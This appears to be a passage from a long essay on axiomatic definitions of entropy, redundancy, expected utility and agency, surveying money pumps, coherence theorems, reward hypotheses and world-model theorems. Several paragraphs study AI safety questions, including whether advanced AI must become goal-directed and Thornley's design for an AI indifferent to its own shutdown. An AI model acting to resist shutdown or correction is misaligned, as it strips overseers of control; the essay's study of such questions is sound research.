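Other researchers accept negative parts. The way the "shared exclusions" measure defines redundancy helps make sense of them. Suppose two coins both land tails, the target is whether they differ, and two observers each see a different coin. Their shared knowledge is that at least one coin landed tails. That leaves three equally likely results, and the coins match in only one of them. The shared knowledge is misleading because it lowers the probability of the truth, that the coins match, from 1/2 to 1/3.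 The redundancy is therefore log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits. Matthias and colleagues think a negative part is acceptable when its supporters can explain it in this way. Gutknecht knows of no such explanation for at least one other measure with negative parts.

People who keep non-negative parts also have something to explain. In Gutknecht's example, Williams and Beer's measure of what the two sources share once the observer knows C is either half a bit or zero, depending on how it is calculated. Supporters of the measure must say which answer they mean or describe two different senses of "share".

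### What the axioms still achieve

Supporters of axioms can fairly claim that none of this would have been discovered without axioms. In the dispute between Shannon's entropy and the sum of squares, for example, each side can now say which practical question its weight suits.

Showing that a set of axioms is inconsistent is also a discovery. Matthias and colleagues compare their results with the proof that nobody can square the circle, and with Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no ranked voting system meets a certain set of reasonable conditions. Without such results, a researcher whose measure has non-negative parts but breaks the chain rule might work for years to repair it. Liardi and colleagues have put the known theorems into an automatic theorem prover, so anyone can check a list of requirements for known conflicts before looking for a measure that meets them.

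These benefits are real, but they don't provide the compelling reason to adopt one definition that Altair hoped for. In the disputes over entropy and redundancy, the axioms show what people give up with each choice. People then have to choose on other grounds, such as the task the measure is for or an example where a measure gives a result they can't accept.

The conflicts may also mean that one word covers several concepts. Nils Bertschinger and his colleagues pointed out that if redundancy means what two observers both know, in the sense that game theorists use, we have no reason to expect the identity axiom to hold. The two observers who each see one coin have some knowledge in common, even though the coins are independent. The axiom is much more natural if redundancy means that the same content is present in both sources. A list that mixes requirements from both concepts could be inconsistent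 even if each concept were coherent.

The same could easily happen with "agent". A list of intuitive requirements might include adapting when actions have different effects and having a clear boundary. Many thermostat-like systems meet the first requirement only if we count their designers as part of the system, which is awkward to reconcile with the second. If a researcher proved that no definition could meet the whole list, it would make sense to ask which requirements belong together before deciding which one to drop.

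## Do axioms about choice show what an agent is like inside?

The best-known axiomatic definition of an agent is the expected utility maximiser. It gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anything whose preferences obey four axioms fits this description. The axioms concern only which options the agent prefers, so it isn't obvious how much we can learn from them about its internal organisation.

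The options are lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if an apple is at least as good as a banana, and a banana at least as good as chocolate, then an apple is at least as good as chocolate.
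- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if a banana comes between an apple and chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

An agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if some utility function gives a higher expected utility to whichever lottery the agent prefers. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

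Suppose someone ranks the apple first and the chocolate last, so we can set their utilities at 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a banana and a 70% chance of an apple with chocolate otherwise, the banana's utility is 0.7. We can now predict choices she has never faced. A ticket that gives a banana half the time and chocolate otherwise has an expected utility of 0.35, and a ticket that gives an apple 40% of the time and chocolate otherwise has 0.40, so she should choose the apple ticket. This follows from the axioms. Independence lets us replace the banana with the lottery she likes equally well, which turns the banana ticket into a 35% chance of an apple with chocolate otherwise, and she prefers a 40% chance of an apple to a 35% chance.

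Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from preferences as well. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on a fair coin landing heads, for the same prize, must think that rain has a probability above 1/2. If she would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on rain, she must think the probability of rain is below 3/4. Comparisons with more tosses narrow the range, as higher powers did in Shannon's proof, and Savage's axioms guarantee enough of them to leave only one possible value.

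### The threat of a sure loss

The strongest argument for the axioms is that people who violate them can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who is choosing between three contracts. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because it pays much more. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each offers more prestige for slightly less money. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. A corrupt dean charges her $20 for each swap, and after three swaps she has her original contract and $60 less.

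An academic who foresees the whole scheme can stop after one swap, because she knows that the next would lead back to the full professorship with less money. Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works on people with foresight. The dean starts by asking for $20 to make no offers and let her keep the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post for free, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her the assistant post for free.

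She reasons backwards from the last offer. If he got as far as offering the assistant post, she would accept it, since she prefers it to the full professorship. So when he offers the associate post, her alternative is the assistant post, and she would take the associate post. Her choice at the start is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. If she prefers the full professorship to the associate post by more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing every offer.

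Many writers on AI safety use a general form of this argument. They say that a sufficiently advanced AI system won't needlessly give up things it values, so it will behave like an expected utility maximiser. They often add that many different "coherence theorems" lead to the same conclusion. If so, expected utility would have the kind of support that the definition of computability got from independent work by several logicians.

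The philosopher Elliott Thornley reports in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems these writers cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about losses. Cox's theorem and the standard betting arguments constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns needless losses, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

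A commenter replied with a short proof that if an agent has a price for switching from any possible world to any other, and nobody can profit by leading it through a circle of switches, then its preferences contain no cycles of three. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The commenter acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every switch already assumes completeness. He thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd, but agreed that no theorem meets it. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) had defended the more modest claim in its title. Such a force could exist even if no theorem guarantees what it finally produces.

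### Must an agent be able to compare everything?

Completeness rules out what philosophers call a preferential gap, where someone has no preference between two options but isn't indifferent between them either. A person may be unable to compare two options even when they have to choose between them. Thornley distinguishes this from indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an eleventh dollar. But a person with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

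The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for people with such gaps. Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar A+, and the album B. The owner of A+ prefers it to A but can't compare B with either. A trader offers her B in exchange for A+, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B. He then offers A in exchange for B, and she may accept again, which leaves her with the egg but without the dollar. This can happen even if she knows about both offers in advance.

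Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She has given up A+, so she refuses A and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album.

Thornley proves that following the policy will not force her into a choice she dislikes somewhere else. Suppose she has turned down A+ and has two options left, and the policy forbids the one she prefers. That option must be worse than A+, and the other is worse still. But she would have foreseen this, so she would not have turned down A+. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades people will offer her, and that she can predict her own later choices.

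Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump is a weak method of exploitation, because the owner might keep the album, and then the trader has only swapped one thing for another. He therefore constructs a pump with four offers. In a version of his example with the egg and the album, the owner has the egg and $2, and can't compare any option that includes the egg with any option that includes the album. The trader makes these offers in order and leaves once the owner accepts one.

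1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg and the other dollar.
2. She pays $2 and keeps only the egg.
3. She swaps everything for the album and $1.
4. She swaps everything for the album alone.

She again reasons backwards. She might accept the final offer, since she can't compare the album with what she has. If she refused the third offer, the album with a dollar, she would risk getting the album without the dollar and could not get anything she prefers to the third offer. So she would accept the third offer if the trader made it. When he asks for $2, she is therefore choosing between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, and she might choose either. If she refuses to pay $1 at the start, she risks ending up with the egg alone and expects nothing that she prefers to the egg with $1. A cautious person pays the dollar, although she could have kept everything by refusing all four offers.

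Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. Someone who has refused to keep the egg with $1 won't later settle for the egg alone, so she has no reason to pay at the start. Gustafsson excludes the policy by assuming that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. In his view, an option she has already turned down is a sunk cost, and it is hard to explain why it should still matter to her.

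That is a good reason to ignore sunk costs in ordinary cases. People who stay to the end of a bad film because they paid for the ticket give up an evening they would have enjoyed more. But Thornley's policy never makes anyone give up something they prefer. It only settles choices that their preferences leave open, and it prevents a loss they care about. It therefore seems doubtful that capable AI systems would refuse to use such a policy. Gustafsson's own claim is about what rationality requires, and someone who finds his assumption compelling can still accept that claim.

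Completeness matters a great deal because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. He can rule out circles of strict preference without it, as in the case of the three contracts, but that isn't enough to prove the theorem.

There may also be practical reasons to build agents with gaps in their preferences. Thornley, who posts on the forum LessWrong as EJT, gives the example of an AI that should have no preference about whether people shut it down. To be useful, it must prefer a good plan to a mediocre one. If its preferences are complete and transitive and it is indifferent between shutdown and the mediocre plan, it must prefer the good plan to shutdown. An agent that can't compare shutdown with either plan avoids this. A definition of "agent" that includes completeness would exclude this design.

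### The same choices from different minds

If a system obeys every axiom, the theorem shows that it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, but not how it chooses. If the noughts-and-crosses planner and the program that looks up its replies make the same choices in every situation, the same utility function fits both.

Even the "as if" claim has little content until someone decides which outcomes count as different. The academic could deny that her preferences are circular by saying that a full professorship is a different outcome when she could have kept it for free. Gustafsson points out that if people may draw any distinctions they like, every sequence of choices is compatible with the axioms. He would treat two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. MacDermott and colleagues had to make a similar decision when they let researchers exclude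 a system's own actions from its possible goals.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) makes the decision in its set-up, which describes a system that acts in a world without chance and values only the state of the world at some final time. The system's action at each step can depend on the time and the current state. An agent with Thornley's policy also has to know which options it has turned down, so it fits this setting only if the state records them.

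For many purposes, it is enough that an agent behaves as if it maximizes a utility function. The economists Dekel and Lipman hold that economic theory should provide predictions and understanding, and a utility function can predict what people will buy without describing how they decide. But the agent structure problem is about how a system decides.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare the utility maximiser to a cash machine, which can be represented as a tireless bank clerk but isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, a perfect utility maximiser, suffers a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, but still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, a representation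 theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

One could object that no mind could work as strangely as Holmes's. The philosopher Lyle Zynda published a construction in 2000 that doesn't rely on such a strange mind. Suppose someone chooses as if she gave rain a probability of 0.3. We can also describe her as having beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10, which we get by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. Her belief in rain is then 3.7 and her belief in a dry day is 7.3. Dividing these numbers by 10 doesn't turn them into probabilities, because they would add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

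The new description also needs a new decision rule, which is to subtract 1 from each belief before multiplying it by the utility. Suppose taking an umbrella has a utility of 8 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 9 if it doesn't. By the ordinary rule, the umbrella is better:

0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6, against 0.7 × 9 = 6.3

By the new rule it is also better:

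2.7 × 8 + 6.3 × 6 = 59.4, against 6.3 × 9 = 56.7

Every total under the new rule is nine times the total under the old one, so both rules lead to the same choices. Savage's theorem shows that only one probability function fits a person's preferences if she maximises expected utility, but it doesn't rule out a different set of beliefs combined with a different rule. A uniqueness theorem for entropy doesn't have this problem, because entropy is a quantity people define, not a hidden state they are trying to discover.

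Zynda's own response was that the two descriptions are notations for the same state of mind, and that only what all such descriptions share is real. On this view, it is a fact that she thinks a dry day is more likely than rain, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. Deciding whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien takes no thought, but deciding between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes a little longer. The natural explanation is that her degrees of belief differ much more in the first pair.

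### What would connect the theorem to a mind

A further assumption has to connect the numbers in the theorem to what is going on inside a person. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is either an unsupported claim about psychology or an uninteresting stipulation.

As a claim about people, expected utility theory conflicts with the evidence. Many people will drive across town to buy groceries for $40 instead of $50, but not to buy a computer for $2,285 instead of $2,295, though they would save $10 either way. Psychologists have found many such patterns and have models that predict them better than expected utility does. One can always make the theory fit by adding the pleasure of a bargain to the utilities, but then "utility" just means whatever makes the theory match the choice.

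The alternative is to stipulate that a person's beliefs and utilities are whatever numbers the theorem assigns her. Meacham and Weisberg judge this stipulation by Carnap's four criteria for an explication. The new concepts are simple and exact, but they aren't similar to the old ones, since most people violate the axioms and so would have no beliefs. They also aren't very fruitful. For example, people want a theory of decision to tell them whether they ought to maximise expected utility, but on this definition anyone who has beliefs and utilities does so by definition.

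This criticism is less damaging for artificial systems, because an engineer could build one that satisfies the axioms. A stipulated utility function can also be useful without describing a mind. In the fruit example, one number for the banana was enough to predict an unlimited range of choices. Meacham and Weisberg are too dismissive when they call the theorem irrelevant if all we want is an "as if" conclusion, though they are considering how people ought to choose, not how to predict their choices.

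A functionalist can reject the demand for anything beyond behaviour. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. If that role is only to produce preferences, then the best description of someone's preferences also describes her beliefs and desires, and the story about Holmes is impossible. This position is consistent, but it implies that a look-up table that makes the right choices has beliefs and desires just as much as a planner does. Anyone who adopts it therefore gives up the distinction that the agent structure problem is about.

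Realists hold instead that beliefs and desires are internal states that help to cause choices. They need evidence that a system has such states, and the theorem doesn't provide any. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that these theorems don't guarantee that the probabilities they construct are the agent's degrees of belief. He prefers to start with probabilities and utilities and then justify a rule for choosing.

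A functionalist can also give beliefs a wider role. Meacham and Weisberg point out that beliefs are connected to perception, memory and emotion as well as to preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. That choice alone suggests that they think the insect is dangerous, but their memories and what they would do in other situations suggest otherwise. For an artificial system, the corresponding test would be whether some internal state changes with new observations and then affects many different decisions. A planner with a world model passes this test, but a look-up table fails because its rows are separate and no two decisions depend on a shared estimate. This wider functionalism seems better suited to the agent structure problem than the narrow version, but applying it requires more than a list of preferences.

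### When a goal fits a reward

Axioms about choice can still reveal the assumptions behind a standard definition. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward signal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such a signal over time. Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which goals this holds for.

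They describe a goal as preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences obey the four axioms, each history has a utility, and one can define the reward at each step as the resulting change in utility. This makes the hypothesis true, but not in a useful way, because the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and calculating it could require a perfect memory. Reinforcement learning normally uses a "Markov" reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

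Bowling and colleagues found the additional axiom that a Markov reward needs. Take two possible futures, and suppose the same step comes before both. The axiom requires that the step multiply the difference in value between the futures by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, whichever two futures they are. If the factor is 1, an agent that has an equal chance of either future doesn't care which of them the step delays. They proved that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if the utility of a step t followed by a history h has the form

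u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is the factor. Setting γ to 1 everywhere gives a plain total of rewards. A constant γ below 1 discounts later rewards, as is common, and letting γ fall to 0 gives tasks that end and start again. The preferences therefore determine which version of reinforcement learning is appropriate, which engineers might otherwise choose for convenience.

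Ordinary goals can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent wants one coffee and one cake, and a second helping of either is worth nothing to it. The first coffee has value but a second adds none, so the factor for drinking a coffee must be 0. But a cake is worth as much after a coffee as before it, so the same factor must be 1. These preferences can obey all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but no Markov reward fits them. The problem disappears if each observation shows the agent what it has already consumed.

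Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved that in some environments there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists. A simple example of such a task is to drive on the same side of the road in two towns, whichever side that is. Suppose the reward depends only on the current town and side, and that always driving on the left and always driving on the right both earn the highest possible total. Then left and right must earn the same reward within each town, so driving on the left in one town and on the right in the other also earns the highest total, even though it fails the task.

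In this example, the goal is a set of acceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues think that stating a goal this way can leave too little need for intelligence, because once someone has specified the policy, the agent only has to carry it out. If the goal is a preference over histories, the agent still has to work out how to satisfy it in an environment it may not know.

Bowling and colleagues neither confirm nor refute the reward hypothesis. They give five separate axioms, and anyone who wants to write a goal as a Markov reward can check the goal against each one. One axiom is completeness, which they note may fail when people compare virtues such as justice and mercy. If the fifth axiom fails, as in the coffee and cake case, a designer can give the agent more informative observations or let the reward depend on its history.

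## What theorems about agent structure gain from a well-justified definition

A list of preferences doesn't settle how a system makes its choices, so Altair starts from performance instead. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* he hopes for a guaranteed minimum of agent structure. If S is a policy's degree of agent structure, the guarantee would have the form

S ≥ f(d, T, L)

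Here d is the gap between the policy's performance and ideal performance, T is the number of steps it has run, and L is the maximum length of a policy's description. The claim is trivially true if f is always zero. Altair wants f to rise towards an ideal agent's score as d and L shrink and T grows. He uses the gap to ideal performance because a fixed number of steps allows only finitely many sequences of actions, so if the required score kept rising, eventually no policy would reach it.

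L is meant to exclude look-up tables, which grow exponentially with T, so it matters how L and T change together. If L stays fixed while T grows, the table's length soon exceeds L. If L grows fast enough, the table always fits, and f can't rise above the score tables get. Altair accepts that the limit may depend on the path L and T take.

"Description length" also needs a careful definition, because "the table you get by running this planner on every history" is a short description of a huge table. The cap therefore has to apply to the number of rows that the policy actually stores. The class of environments, the performance measure and S are undefined too.

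Another theorem Altair would like is that policies that perform well contain a model of their environment. People have proved several versions of this, using very different definitions of a model.

### Regulators and their models

The oldest version is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. Its usual summary is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator sees the state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if it minimises the outcome's Shannon entropy, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

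For example, on cold nights a greenhouse reaches 20 degrees with the heater on and 5 with it off. On warm nights it reaches 35 with the heater on and 20 with it off. A regulator that heats on only 80% of cold nights sometimes gets 20 degrees and sometimes 5, and heating on all of them would make the temperature more predictable. In general, if one state sometimes leads to one outcome and sometimes to another, moving probability from the outcome that is rarer overall to the more common one lowers the entropy. So the best regulator gets a single outcome from each state. If two actions produce that outcome, it can drop one without loss. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always takes the same action in the same state, and Conant and Ashby interpreted this mapping from states to actions as a model.

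Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that this shows only that the regulator has a deterministic policy. That policy could even be constant. If a greenhouse stays at 20 degrees in all weather with the heater off, the best regulator never turns the heater on, and its "model" of the weather maps every condition to "off". Low entropy also doesn't require a comfortable temperature, since a greenhouse that is always at 5 degrees is perfectly predictable.

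Wentworth published a repair in 2021 that adds a memory and a second observation. Suppose one doctor reads a patient's test results and writes a note. A colleague sees only the note, and later learns which decision she has to make. If only one decision could come up, the first doctor could just write "operate". But suppose the colleague might have to decide whether to give a drug that is worth giving only when the chance of infection is above 35%. Then results that imply a 30% chance need a different note from results that imply 40%. With a wide enough range of possible decisions, the note must preserve the probability of every condition given the results.

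That is much closer to what people mean by a model, because it supports many decisions that nobody specified in advance. However, a note that copies the raw test results would also support those decisions. The repaired theorem shows which information must be kept in memory, but not in what form.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

Richens and colleagues assume more about what the agent can do. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. The agent counts as general up to depth n if its chance of achieving any goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ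 times the best possible chance.

They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. They prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate such an estimate, and that if the true probability is P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent and a probability of 1/2, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent needs a depth of 501 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

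The proof gives the agent choices between two bets. Suppose a worn lift button works 70% of the time. The agent rings one of two bells to choose its bet, then presses the button ten times. It wins the left-hand bet if the button works at most k times, and the right-hand bet if the button works more than k times. The agent can't affect how often the button works, so it can only choose the likelier bet. The chance that the button works more than 6 times is 65%, and the chance that it works more than 7 times is 38%, so a perfect agent rings the right-hand bell when k is 6 and the left-hand bell when k is 7. An observer who knows nothing about lifts can conclude from this switch that the button works between about 65% and 74% of the time. Longer series of presses narrow the range.

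An agent that cares only about the next step reveals much less about the probabilities in its environment. To choose between two buttons, it has to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either one is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract any useful bound on these probabilities from such an agent, even an optimal one.

The extracted numbers are close to the environment's real probabilities, unlike the "as if" beliefs that a representation theorem assigns. Richens and colleagues point out that a representation theorem may fit a world model even to a policy that acts at random.

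But they say the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A look-up table with a row for every goal and history could choose all the right actions, and an observer would extract the same model from it. "Contain" here means that the information is recoverable from behaviour. Wentworth, who set out his version of the problem as johnswentworth, gives the good regulator theorem no credit because it concerns only behaviour, and by that standard this theorem would get none. He also rejects any solution in which the environment has no hidden state.

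The theorem is still useful to someone who doesn't care how the agent works inside. It implies that developers can't build a general agent of this kind without it learning how its environment behaves. An overseer could also use the extracted model to check plans in a field she understands less well than the agent does, but she would have to be careful about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.006 for a perfect agent at depth 51. That is six times the probability itself, so the agent might have learned nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand tries.

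Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the models extracted from them. The models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy increased with the depth of goals the agents could handle, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

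Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem in 2024, about agents that adapt to changes in their environment instead of to new goals. They showed that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model. For example, a machine might have two warning lamps that always light up together because the circuit of one drives the other. To achieve goals with the machine as it is, an agent only needs to predict what its actions will do to the pair. But if someone cuts the wire to one lamp, the agent can't predict the other without knowing which drives which. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

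### Changing the assumptions

The main weakness of the 2025 theorem is the goals it uses. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call these goals unnatural and note that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The bets about the lift button in effect test whether the agent knows a probability. If an agent does well on all such bets, it isn't surprising that an observer can work out the probability from its choices.

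Harwood and colleagues at Dovetail consider an agent that is optimal for a single reward function, a much more standard kind of goal. In an environment with n states and m actions, there are m^n policies that assign one action to each state. If every environment is equally likely in advance, each policy is best in an equal share of them, because swapping the effects of the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows down the possible environments by a factor of m^n, which is n log m bits of information.

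For 20 states and 5 actions, this is 46 bits of information about an environment with 1,900 independent probabilities. For a simplified thermostat that distinguishes "cold" from "warm" and can turn the heating on or off, it is 2 bits. In general, this quantity exactly equals the number of bits needed to write the policy down, so we can't use the result to distinguish a policy that has a world model from a bare list of actions. Harwood and colleagues don't claim that we can, and they make no claim about the form of any internal model.

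Cifuentes (2026), another Dovetail researcher, kept the original goals and relaxed other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* allows agents to choose at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. The method requires this limit because an agent that chooses a bell by tossing a fair coin always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be good only at goals that offer a choice between two sequences, a far smaller set.

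Cifuentes then extends the theorem to environments the agent can't fully see. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which he finds counterintuitive. A blindfolded agent that presses controls at random will eventually have tried the lift button ten times, so it only has to choose the right bell at the start. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out. The theorem still holds in this case because the goals refer to the real states of the environment. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, a fully blindfolded agent wouldn't need to know the probabilities, and nobody could extract them. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

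Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average and calculates how much choosing the worse bet reduces performance. If one bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, an agent that picks the worse one a tenth of the time wins 74% of its bets instead of 80%, a relative drop of 7.5%. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always picks the worse bet wins 49% instead of 51%, a relative drop of only about 4%. An agent that performs well on average must therefore know which bet is better when the probabilities are far apart, but not when they are close.

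Nayebi's treatment of hidden states resembles Wentworth's example of the note between doctors. If two histories call for opposite bets, an agent that does well must remember something different after each. Its memory has to preserve the differences that the tasks test, and he stresses that no theorem can show that it must preserve any others. For example, tasks that fall into separate blocks favour a modular memory, and tasks that switch between regimes favour a variable that tracks the current regime.

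He describes such variables as resembling "functional primitives of emotion". A forum summary, also called *What Capable Agents Must Know*, goes further in its subtitle, which says that AI consciousness may be an inevitable byproduct of capability. The mathematics concerns a variable that differs between regimes. Whether that variable has anything to do with emotion or consciousness depends entirely on definitions that need their own justification.

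The table compares what counts as a model in these theorems with what Wentworth asks for. The verdicts in the last column follow from the definitions, assuming that the lookup table performs as well as any other policy.

| Result | Required performance | What counts as a model | Would a look-up table have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Makes the outcome as predictable as possible | A fixed action for each state | Yes |
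| Wentworth's repair | Best choice in a wide range of later decisions | A memory that preserves the probabilities | Yes, if it stores the whole history |
| Richens and colleagues | Near-best success at every goal up to some depth | Probabilities that an observer can extract | Yes |
| Harwood and colleagues | Best policy for one reward | Information about the environment | Yes |
| Nayebi | Low average loss on a set of tests | A memory that separates the histories the tests separate | Yes, if it stores the whole history |
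| Wentworth's problem (unsolved) | Robust steering of distant parts of the world | A separate subsystem that answers queries | No |

### Flint's objections

Wentworth's version is the most demanding because it requires the world model to be a subsystem that takes in observations and answers queries from a separate search process. Alex Flint, whose definition of an optimising system covers builders and their house, doubted in the comments that good performance could imply such a division.

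Flint described an agent that starts with a rough plan and draws a batch of random guesses about how the world works. It checks each guess against the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that would help if the guess were true, with bigger adjustments for guesses that fit the evidence better. It then repeats this with new guesses. The agent should end up with the same plan as if it had first worked out what to believe and then planned, yet it never stores its overall beliefs anywhere. In a later comment on johnswentworth's post, Flint argued that for every neatly divided agent there is an equally good agent without the division, so the best agents can't all be neatly divided.

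Flint conceded that his version will generally need more computation, and said it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version keeps modelling and planning separate. Altair's bound has no variable for computation. T counts steps in the environment and L measures length, and Flint's program might be no longer than the one it replaces. A theorem showing that an agent has separate parts would probably also need to cap the computation the agent may do at each step. Altair doesn't need his agent to be divided so cleanly, but he would still need some way to recognise a world model that is never stored in one place.

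Flint also suggested systems that steer distant parts of the world without planning. In one example, someone finds a security flaw and writes a program that waits 24 hours, then takes over computers across the internet. Adam Jermyn replied that the program works only until someone patches the flaw, so it isn't robust. Eigil Rischel added that a random computer is very unlikely to contain such a program unless a programmer put it there, and the programmer has a world model. Flint answered that a random lump of matter is even less likely to contain a programmer.

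They found natural selection harder to classify. Flint imagined a computer that sends out simple robots each day and builds more of whichever kind did best the day before. It is hard to locate a world model in this process. Someone could speed it up by training a program to predict how well a design will do, then searching for designs with good predictions. The faster process clearly has both a model and a search. In this case, making the process more efficient gives it separate parts. This fits the theorem Flint would like to see, though he suspects that separating the model from the search is only one of many architectures that would work.

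### How close is this to Shannon's theorem?

In Altair's comparison, an intuitive criterion of robust optimisation corresponds to Shannon's axioms, and a particular agent structure corresponds to his formula.

Altair's criterion is only loosely comparable to Shannon's axioms, because the axioms restrict the measure of uncertainty, while the criterion restricts policies and not the measure of agent structure, S. His inequality contains S, so someone has to define S before anyone can prove the inequality. That makes the inequality more like Shannon's coding theorem, which relates entropy, already defined, to the length of messages.

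A closer counterpart to the uniqueness theorem would start with requirements on S. Altair suggests that ideal agents should get the highest score and look-up tables perhaps zero. One could add that relabelling a policy's internal states shouldn't change the score, and that a component the policy never uses shouldn't raise it. These requirements are easy to accept but far too weak to single out one measure. If S runs from 0 to 1 and meets all of them, so does S squared, and a half-working planner that scores 0.5 on S scores 0.25 on S squared. Shannon's proof relies mainly on the grouping rule, and Altair has no comparable rule for how the agent structure of a system depends on its components. Adding the components' scores wouldn't work, because ten planners working against each other are not ten times as much of an agent as one.

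Uniqueness also has to mean something different for agent structure. Shannon's axioms determine entropy up to the choice of unit, but many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as Flint's agent shows. A theorem could at best single out one structure up to differences that don't matter, which would first require deciding which differences matter. Logicians still disagree about which differences matter between algorithms.

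Nayebi comes closest to a uniqueness result. He proves that if two agents lose almost nothing on the tests and neither has a more detailed memory than it needs, they must sort histories into the same groups, though the labels may differ. This constrains the agents' internal structure, but the theorem doesn't distinguish between an agent that works out its action from the group by planning and one that looks the action up in a table with one row per group.

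Part of Altair's hope still holds despite these differences. People can judge whether a criterion of good steering is reasonable without a view about mechanisms, just as they can judge the grouping rule without knowing Shannon's formula. If it turned out that every policy of limited size needed one specific organisation to meet a reasonable criterion, that organisation would be worth studying whatever we called it.

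### Can a theorem justify its own definitions?

Whether a positive solution would support its own definition of "agent", as Dovetail expects, depends on how researchers arrive at that definition.

When Garrabrant raised the problem in 2019, he asked whether anyone could define its vague terms so that the claim is true, useful and in the spirit of the original question. He mostly expected the answer to be no. He wanted a class of architectures that can be described both by what they do and by how they are built. If each description had a separate justification, a proof that they describe the same class would be good evidence that the class is natural, like the proofs that different definitions of computability agree.

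Such a proof has to work in both directions, but Altair's inequality covers only the step from behaviour to structure. The step from structure to behaviour can also fail. Flint pointed out that a general-purpose modelling and planning program running on his computer and connected to real sensors would be too slow to do anything interesting.

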